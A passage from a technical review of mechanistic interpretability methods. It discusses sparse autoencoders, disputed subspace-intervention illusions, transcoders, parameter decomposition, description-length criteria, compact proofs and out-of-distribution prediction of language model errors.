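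They did find one clear difference, which was that latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while most latents in the random networks continued to respond to one word or a few. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. So training does change what an SAE finds, but the change may not show up in an average interpretability score.

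*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained network but froze an SAE's encoder or decoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. Replacing the real activations with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only modestly more than using a fully trained SAE's. SAEs whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

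Learned dictionaries did clearly better on a more demanding task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity on biomedical matching tasks. The score is 1 if the right match always ranks first and ½ if it always ranks second. The SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary, which scored lower than the unprocessed vectors.

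Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something to its input, and that an SAE may describe this correctly. A latent for "Paris" in such a network would accurately describe the activations, but it would reflect a fact about the text.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Interventions should help because they test what the later layers do with an activation, but they can also create the effect they appear to reveal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the signal seems to travel through h₃.

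Suppose the base input is 1 and we copy parts of the hidden state from a run on 5.

| What we copy | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along the direction (1,1,0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, we changed the output to 5 without changing h₃. The direction we copied along combines h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but is zero on every ordinary input. Copying along this direction makes h₂ nonzero, which activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. The parasite features of 2026 arise in the same way.

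They found a similar case in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons that earlier researchers thought contributed little to this task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent means the preference disappeared.

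| What they copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the next weights ignore, as we would expect of a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful.

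Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They judge an algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is perfect for the odd direction in the small network. They also observed that the network can be said to copy its input in two ways. Writing a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, the output is

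√2·a − √2·b + h₃ = x − x + x.

In this description, a carries the signal, b cancels it, and h₃ carries it again. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that a rotation makes the "illusory" direction take the role of h₃, and that their labels for this network are artificial.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects h₃ itself. With the inputs above, they copied only the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights can read, and got 1.8 instead of 5. They got 1.8 because they left that part shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the direction (1,1,0)/√2 then passes too, because a network with one output has only one readable direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

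They objected to the GPT-2 result because the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they saw as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about half the preference is significant because several components usually contribute to an answer.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) replace this dispute about a word with a measurement. They compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the small network, a, b and h₃ change the output by +4, −4 and +4, and the whole state changes it by +4. In GPT-2's MLP layer,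 the learned direction achieved 46.7 percent and the whole layer −8 percent, so if the approximation holds, the rest of the layer must push back by about 55 points. The supposedly faithful direction also has a larger effect than its whole state, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is illusory.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at most places in the networks they studied, distributed alignment search picked out a part of the state with a larger effect on the output than the whole state. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed it to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared. The excess therefore comes largely from the objective, though part of the network's state really can move the output that far.

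They don't think this settles what to call an illusion. If a network really did send two signals that cancelled each other, copying the whole state would show no effect, and the comparison would miss both.

### Transcoders

An SAE reads and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts its output, so its latents describe the step between two states. For an MLP layer with input x, training minimises

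‖MLP(x) − Dz‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where z = ReLU(Ex + b).

Each transcoder latent adds a certain direction to the output if the input has a certain property. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to all later layers.

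But a transcoder can predict the right output using a rule the model doesn't use. Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLUs per entry, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). Transcoders normally found this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises p and outputs p, although the model itself processes p like any other input. The transcoder's latents for the first three entries also shifted so that they didn't respond to p.

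The sparsity penalty explains this, because it is lower for one active latent than for three. Suppose the extra latent computes p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is the only one active near p. At p, the first three entries of its output are (1, 1, 1), which matches the model. If we raise the first input entry to 1.1, the model outputs (1.1, 1, 1) but the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

Olah proposes penalising this kind of difference by comparing Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians removed the memorising latent. Olah presents the work as preliminary and sees two difficulties. A transcoder can partly avoid the penalty through latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because features that share neurons probably blur the real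 model's Jacobian.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another failure, in a network of logical operations whose true circuit the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. A reader of the resulting circuit would conclude that the network skips its intermediate results.

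Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of the problem in a language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they replaced all four MLP layers of a small model with transcoders trained together to preserve the final output. The model's loss rose by as little as 0.32. It rose by 1.6 to 2.2 when they gave each transcoder the original model's activations instead of the earlier transcoders' output, although this should have made the task easier. The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Those trained one layer at a time were more robust.

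### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's own architecture and splits its weights into parts. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues use, each weight matrix becomes a sum,

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

The part UVᵀ measures how far the input lies along the direction V and adds a corresponding amount of U to the output. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), made every part as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced these smaller parts.

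Besides adding up to the original weights, the parts should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should not change the output. To enforce this, a helper network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies each part by a number between its g and 1, and penalises any change in the model's final predictions. It picks some of these numbers at random and searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep g low and discourage parts that matter on many inputs.

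The requirement is strict mainly because of the words "in any combination". For example, suppose a layer copies the first entry of its input, "red", to one neuron and the second, "square", to another. The natural decomposition has one part for each entry. We could add a third part that reads and writes along (1,1)/√2, put its negative in the remainder so that the sum is unchanged, and mark only the third part as important for red squares.

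| Parts switched on | Output for a red square |
|---|---|
| "Red square" only | (1, 1) |
| "Red square" and "red" | (2, 1) |
| All three | (2, 2) |

The first row is correct and uses one part instead of two, but the other rows are wrong, so the compound fails. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same reasoning to exclude a giant lookup table with a separate part for every input.

In the other network that shares this layer, the next neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its two weights form a single part that reads along (1,1), and this part matters only for red squares. Splitting it into a "red" weight and a "square" weight would make two parts matter where one is enough. The method therefore favours different decompositions for the two networks, although their activations are identical.

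Bushnaq and colleagues report that these methods recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms that share neurons or need several dimensions. The language model they decomposed is small, with 67 million parameters, or 28 million without the vectors for individual words. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use and about 205 mattered at each position in a text. Some parts describe computations spread across several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. For instance, removing the interaction between one pair of parts destroyed attention to the most recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them.

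With every part switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important parts, it was 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The requirement about combinations also holds only loosely. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure. After 320 steps, they diverged by 40 and bore little relation to the original's.

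Even a perfect split of the weights would leave out some of the rules, because the parts interact when their outputs combine at a neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one part influences another, but they acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from the resulting graph alone.

### What remains a choice

Parameter decomposition removes some of the freedom that SAEs leave, because its result depends little on the size of the dictionary, which decides how finely an SAE divides its features. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents they had.

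The choice of inputs still affects which decomposition is best. Suppose the copying layer receives only red squares and blue circles. One part that reads along (1,1) and another that reads along (1,−1) add up exactly to the layer's weights, and only the first ever matters, so this split is better than "red" and "square". If all four kinds of object appear equally often, the weights are the same but "red" and "square" is the better split. Over one object of each kind, "red" and "square" matter twice each, for a total of four, while the part along (1,1) matters three times and the part along (1,−1) twice, for a total of five. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) deliberately decomposes a model only for the data of interest, to save computing power. Researchers must also decide what to split. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions a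 related method that reconstructs gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the output, instead of the weights.

They must also decide how much robustness to demand. If they demand too little, the lookup table qualifies again, but if they demand too much, an adversary can use faint interference from unused parts to rule out decompositions that seem correct. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing the level by asking which ablations people will want to perform. This ties the answer to a purpose, much as some philosophers do for the voltage device.

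Different random seeds still give different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, and the cosine similarity averaged about 0.5 for the directions that parts read and write, and 0.28 for whole parts. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.81, although they are the ones that can substitute a different mechanism. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.44, so the training objective accounts for much of the gap.

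Some of the disagreement could be harmless. If a mechanism needs a whole plane, two runs may divide the plane along different axes, as SAEs do. Grouping the parts into larger components should then make the runs agree more, but it raised their similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the team had not tuned its grouping method carefully.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a space of equally faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one. Their results fit that view, but they also fit the possibility that training hasn't found the best decomposition. Telling these apart would require two decompositions of the same model that both remain faithful under strong adversarial testing and can't be converted into each other.

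## Compression as a criterion

When two decompositions of a network pass the same tests, one may still be simpler than the other. The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, measures simplicity in bits. To pass some data on to another person, we can send an explanation and then whatever corrections they need to recover the data from it. The total is the two-part description length,

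L(data) = L(explanation) + L(data, given the explanation),

and the principle prefers the explanation with the smallest total.

A string of 1,000 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in two places takes 1,000 bits to copy out. Stating the rule takes perhaps 100 bits, and locating each exception among the 1,000 positions takes about 10, so the rule and exceptions together take about 120. The total would be 1,000 bits again if there were no rule and every digit were recorded separately, or if the rule itself listed every digit.

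### Charging for the mapping

The automaton that Putnam mapped onto a rock has short rules, but only his list of assignments links the rock's physical states to the automaton's states, A and B, so a run of a million steps needs a list with a million entries. We could replace the list with a procedure that works out how much time has passed and runs the automaton for that long. But the procedure would then contain the automaton, and the rock would contribute nothing to the computation. In an ordinary computer, a single rule such as "above two volts means 1" can cover every memory cell for a run of any length.

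Contrived mappings therefore make an explanation longer, if we count the mapping as part of the explanation. This applies to the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' theorem about causal abstraction. With 1,000 inputs, swapping one coordinate between every pair gives 999,000 mixtures, and the table needs an entry for each. A program could compute the entries instead, but it would have to contain both the algorithm and the network, so it would be longer than a description of the network alone. By contrast, a single direction in a 16-dimensional space takes 16 numbers to specify, no matter how many inputs there are.

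*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) turns this idea into a theory of implementation. An interpretation must match physical states to machine states and machine inputs to physical interventions, while preserving the machine's counterfactuals. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. The companion paper *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (Millhouse, 2018) explains that, on this view, implementation is a matter of degree and a more complex machine may have a longer mapping.

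This criterion resolves the rock example but doesn't settle whether Shagrir's voltage device computes AND or OR. Each reading needs one voltage threshold to separate 0 from 1, so the two mappings are about equally long.

### The red square in bits

Sparse dictionaries are more like the voltage device, so the differences in description length are small and depend on details. Suppose we describe each coloured shape by naming its active latents. In a dictionary of N latents, each name takes log₂ N bits. We ignore for now how strongly each latent is active and the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

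| Object | "red", "square" | "red", "square", "red square" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Red circle or blue square | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Red square | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |

The larger dictionary uses 0.42 fewer bits for each red square but 0.58 more for each red circle or blue square, which have only one feature. It therefore uses fewer bits overall only if red squares are more than about 1.41 times as common as red circles and blue squares combined. If all four objects are equally common, describing one of each takes 4 bits with the smaller dictionary and 4.75 with the larger. Describing 60 red squares and 40 single-feature objects takes 160 bits with the smaller dictionary and 158.5 with the larger.

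If we also count the bits needed to store the dictionary, the extra direction adds 16 bits at 8 bits per number. In the second collection, it takes about 1,060 objects to save that many bits.

Under the compression criterion, the preferred decomposition depends on which inputs we collect, even though the network stays the same. The criterion also leaves out the next layer, like any method that uses only activations.

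### Choosing an SAE by its length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. We send the decoder once and then, for each activation, the names and strengths of its active latents. With k active latents out of m, and B bits for each strength, an activation takes roughly

k(B + log₂ m) bits.

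They compared an SAE for GPT-2 with two extremes, using 7 bits per strength.

| Description | Active latents | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 numbers | none | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

The last figure follows from the paper's formula, although the paper prints 13,993. The comparison favors the SAE, which leaves 7 percent of the variance unexplained while the other two descriptions are exact. It also leaves out the decoder because we send it only once. Leaving it out is reasonable for 25,000 directions but not for the last row, whose dictionary is far larger than any collection of text.

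The formula weighs dictionary size against sparsity, which Peng and colleagues' definition of an efficient dictionary treats separately. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every latent's name, so for this SAE it shortens the description only if at least three of the 65 active latents become unnecessary. A sparsity penalty alone would favor any reduction in active latents, however large the dictionary had to be.

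To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable error, train many SAEs that meet it, round the strengths as coarsely as the error allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. They tried this on MNIST's handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries had latents for small fragments of digits, and very wide ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the data. The SAE with the shortest description had an intermediate width, and its latents were for pen strokes that several digits share. However, they trained the SAEs on the images themselves, so there was no network whose mechanism the strokes could match.

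### What counts as short

Charging the same price for every name is wasteful, because a good code gives common events short names. With such a code, reporting whether a latent is on or off costs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where p is the probability that it is on. Ayonrinde and colleagues used this to compare a dictionary of two features with one that also has a latent for their combination. In our example, if half the objects are red and half are square, the costs per object are as follows.

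| Share of objects that are red squares | "red", "square" | With "red square" added | Either dictionary, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (colour and shape independent) | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| 45% (strongly correlated) | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.47 |

The first two columns confirm that the compound latent shortens the description only when red squares are common enough. But those columns are for codes that report each latent separately. The last column is for a code that describes the whole list of active latents at once and can exploit every regularity in it. With that code, both dictionaries give the same description length, because each one's list determines the other's.

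Ayonrinde and colleagues use separate codes so that people can understand each latent without keeping track of the others, a property they call independent additivity. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it is based on what readers need, and the network's computation need not meet it.

They also consider nested features such as "animal" and "bird". Suppose half of all texts are about animals and half of those are about birds.

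| Latents | Code | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|
| "bird" and "animal other than a bird" | Each latent separately | 1.62 |
| "animal" and "bird" | Each latent separately | 1.81 |
| "animal" and "bird" | "bird" only when "animal" is on | 1.50 |

With separate codes, the "bird" latent has absorbed "animal" in the shortest description, but with the third code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues propose, the shortest description keeps the general latent. Whether description length favours absorption therefore depends on the code we pick.

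A standard reply is that the choice of language hardly matters because, as Millhouse notes, changing the reference machine lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. This reply works when one explanation is millions of bits shorter than its rival, but not for the red square, where a short rule converts either list of latents into the other. However many objects we describe, the shortest programs that use the two dictionaries can differ only by about the length of that rule, and a change of language can easily reverse so small a difference.

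Bennett (2024) raises a more general doubt in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that simplicity is a property of a description's form, whereas generalising to new cases is part of its function, so any link between the two depends on how we interpret the description.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide an explanation's length into the length needed to state the parts and their wiring, and the length needed to relate the parts to human ideas. Under their parsimony criterion, breaking a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the first at least as much as it lengthens the second. Since we know the network exactly, they set a limit on error and minimise length within it, rather than adding error to the total. The explanation must also allow us to rebuild each part, so describing a part as "a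 mathematical function" is not enough, even though it is true.

Their worked example is a small classifier that labels an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the network.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Original wiring, with the two tasks linked | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
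| Link removed | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The third diagram has a shorter description than the second, however many bits we assign to each weight, box or wire, because it has fewer weights, boxes and wires. It is shorter than the single matrix only if a box or wire takes less than about nine times as many bits as a weight. With one-bit weights and the same 16 bits per box or wire, the single matrix would have the shortest description, and we would lose the separation between animals and colours.

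Gauderis and colleagues regard the effort of interpretation as subjective and don't measure it. Instead, they propose codes that give shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people find easier to understand, such as sparse ones, and prove that compression then always improves the explanation. The proof is sound, but it relies on codes that already favor readable parts.

### Compact proofs

We can also measure an explanation by the work it saves. Suppose we want to prove that a network answers correctly on at least 95 percent of its possible inputs. We can always run it on every input, which requires no understanding. If we know how the network works, we may be able to cover many inputs with one calculation, which shortens the proof.

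Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. Here are three of the 102 kinds of proof they wrote.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
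|---|---|---|
| Run all 17 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof works because, in a network of this design, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on all the inputs that combine them. The third uses almost everything the team had learned. One step relies on some quantities barely varying, and without that step the guarantee falls to 34.9 percent, while checking the proof takes about the same amount of computation. Some of the shortest proofs also gave better guarantees for networks that more closely fitted the team's simplified picture of attention.

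The length of the proof corresponds roughly to the first part of a description length, and the lost accuracy to the second. But the two are in different units, so they can't be added. A short proof with a weak guarantee and a long one with a strong guarantee can each be the best proof of its length.

Compact proofs have been most useful for comparing explanations that other researchers had published. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. One earlier team had concluded that such networks multiply matrices representing the shuffles, and another that they sort shuffles into families called cosets. Wu and colleagues found further structure that explains both observations, and turned their account into a proof that runs about three times faster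 than checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy above zero for any of them, and the matrix account was too incomplete to yield a useful guarantee.

Interventions had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network they knew could not use cosets, the results were still in the same direction as the coset team's.

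A good guarantee supports an explanation more strongly than a bad one undermines it. A guarantee can be bad because someone turned the informal explanation into a proof clumsily. The proof must also assume the worst about everything the explanation omits. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the errors were small, but the proof had to allow for the possibility that they combined in the most harmful way, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, a correct explanation of a large network might not permit a short proof.

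### Ties

Several explanations may be equally short even after we fix a code. For example, if two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, the circuits {A} and {B} are equally short. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparse explanations did not single one out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are more optimistic. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The three they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it makes it worse, or more exactly if it is at a local maximum of

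log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

If complexity is measured in bits, this is the negative of the two-part description length. But a hard-to-vary explanation is only a local maximum, and there can be many of those, so two quite different explanations can both be hard to vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that choosing by description length makes an SAE's explanation unique, but *Interpretability as Compression* contains no proof of this, and two explanations can tie even in the red square example. They acknowledge that interpretability still has no agreed definition of simplicity. One can count the entities in an explanation, count its bits, or find the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. When all four coloured shapes are equally common, adding a "red square" latent reduces the number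 of active latents but increases the number of bits.

The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can be simple because a great many programs compute it, even if none of them is especially short. This may be a better measure of how simple a function is, but it doesn't help decide which of those programs a network runs.

### The shortest description and the mechanism

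The shortest description can also be wrong about the network. The circuits M and M* both compare two pairs of objects. Written as tables of outputs, M takes 12 bits, 4 for each of its three gates. M* takes 22, because it computes the answer from all four objects in one step, which requires a table with 16 entries. If a device has the parts of M* and the data consist only of its answers, M is still the shorter description by 10 bits, even though the device has no separate part for the second comparison.

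We can correct this by adding the results of interventions to the data. If we zero the part that compares the first pair, the device's answers don't change. Someone who thought that part was the first comparison in M would predict the wrong answer for 8 of the 16 inputs. Naming each of these inputs takes 4 bits, which brings M's total to 44 bits, now more than M*'s. Compression is therefore a way to weigh an explanation's length against its failures, not a replacement for interventions, and we have to decide which failures to include.

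Not every compression is an explanation, even given a perfect record of interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

Defenders of compression can reply that training favours compressible solutions, so the shortest description is likely to be close to the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network generalises only by learning regularities in its data, and that regularities make compression possible. This is a good reason to expect that what a network has learned has some short description, but a weaker reason to expect the network to carry out that description in the most economical way.

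The networks that combine shuffles provide more direct evidence. They can represent shuffles of five objects with either of two sets of four-dimensional matrices. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for one set and 100 for the other, and networks learn the first set much more often. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the available sets of matrices, networks more often learn the sets that need smaller circuits. The matrices' dimensions don't predict how often networks learn a set.

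This suggests that training tends to produce smaller circuits, at least on this task, though the number of neurons is only a rough measure of description length in bits. In the same experiments, some of the networks without a good guarantee were exceptions. They had learned less regular versions of the circuit, with larger weights and worse performance on the training objective, so an accurate description of them is longer than the tidy one.

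A simple algorithm can still be a good description of a network that departs from it slightly. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows an algorithm M except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm would match the network exactly, but we might still prefer to say that the network follows M and misrepresents that input. They suggest that ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

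## Prediction on new inputs as a criterion

A short description of a network can be right about every intervention tried so far and still fail on the next input. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to judge computational explanations by how well they predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. Their argument has four premises.

1. Implementation is a minimal notion, and one system can implement many algorithms at once.
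2. We see only a small sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks we care about are open-ended and often vaguely defined.
3. A good explanation therefore describes the system's competence compactly and predicts what it will do in new circumstances.
4. An algorithm predicts behaviour on a new input only if the system itself connects that input to the algorithm's variables.

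We should therefore prefer accounts whose variables the system extends to new inputs. The third premise depends on what we want from an explanation, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who only wants to know how a model reached one particular answer has less reason to accept the premise.

### From faces to arrows

Their example is a child who succeeds at the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose we think the child follows the circuit M, which compares the objects in each pair (B₁ and B₂) and then compares the results. The child can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If M describes the child's competence, we can replace the faces with arrows and expect the child to succeed. The child only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of the third and fourth objects, and B₂ will then indicate whether the arrows match.

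If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the first test did not measure the competence we had in mind. At best, B₂ would represent sameness within some limited domain, such as facial expression.

A contrived translation makes no such prediction. Suppose we have built a lookup table for 1,000 inputs, as in the proof about unrestricted translations. The table has no value of B₁ for a new input, so we fill it in by working out the algorithm's answer ourselves, and the entry will be correct whatever the network does with that input. If we use a fixed direction instead, we read B₁ from the network's activation, and the reading can be wrong.

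The theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists. It does not show whether anyone could learn that translation from a sample, or whether a translation learned from a sample would work on the remaining inputs. Geiger and colleagues warn that more powerful search methods can more easily find a variable that exists only on the inputs used in the search. They suggest that the need to predict behaviour on new inputs may partly justify the focus on linear translations, although they expect to need more complex ones too.

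### Predicting a language model's mistakes

If a model usually solves a task by computing certain variables, its answer to a new question is probably wrong when it fails to compute them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mostly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies between two others, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and pretending, when instructed, not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model, using only inputs that the model had answered correctly.

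Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. In the name task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Suppose the model answers a new sentence with the second name. We copy the variable's value from that run into runs on sentences the model handled correctly. If the model then switches to the second name in those sentences, the variable had a definite value on the new sentence, and we predict that the answer is right. Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction.

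Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the probability the model gave its own answer, and with ordinary classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from activations, regardless of the activations' causal role. They then changed the inputs in ways that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. The scores below are the chance that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary classifier reads the activation at the last word of the prompt.

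| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Model's confidence (best version) | Ordinary classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| An extra, misleading exam option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

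Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods'. It had no consistent advantage on unchanged inputs. In the price task, for example, it scored 0.91 and the ordinary classifier scored 0.96. This pattern fits the argument of Geiger and colleagues, who cite the study, because many features track correct answers on familiar inputs but fewer still do on new ones.

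The near-perfect score for names calls for some caution because the method lets researchers infer the variable's expected value either from the model's answer or from the new sentence itself. Inferring it from the sentence amounts to knowing the right answer, which we could simply compare with the model's.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether variables that pass intervention tests predict well. Prediction generally improved as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose, but the relation disappeared when IIA was close to perfect. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly on changed inputs, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when interventions can't separate two decompositions, because their candidate locations for a variable have similar IIA, we might prefer the location that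 better predicts the model's successes.

### A partial replication on code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to programs. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each was correct. The researchers found a six-dimensional subspace that controlled this verdict and used it to predict whether the verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on the others.

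| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods' performance fell much less than the ordinary classifier's when the language changed. Random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages, so the advantage came from the particular subspace, not its small size. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative.

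Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on programming-contest problems and tested them on practical tasks that call software libraries, both causal methods scored slightly below chance for Qwen3-Coder. When they trained on the practical tasks and tested on the contest problems, both methods scored about 0.69, close to the score obtained using the model's own confidence.

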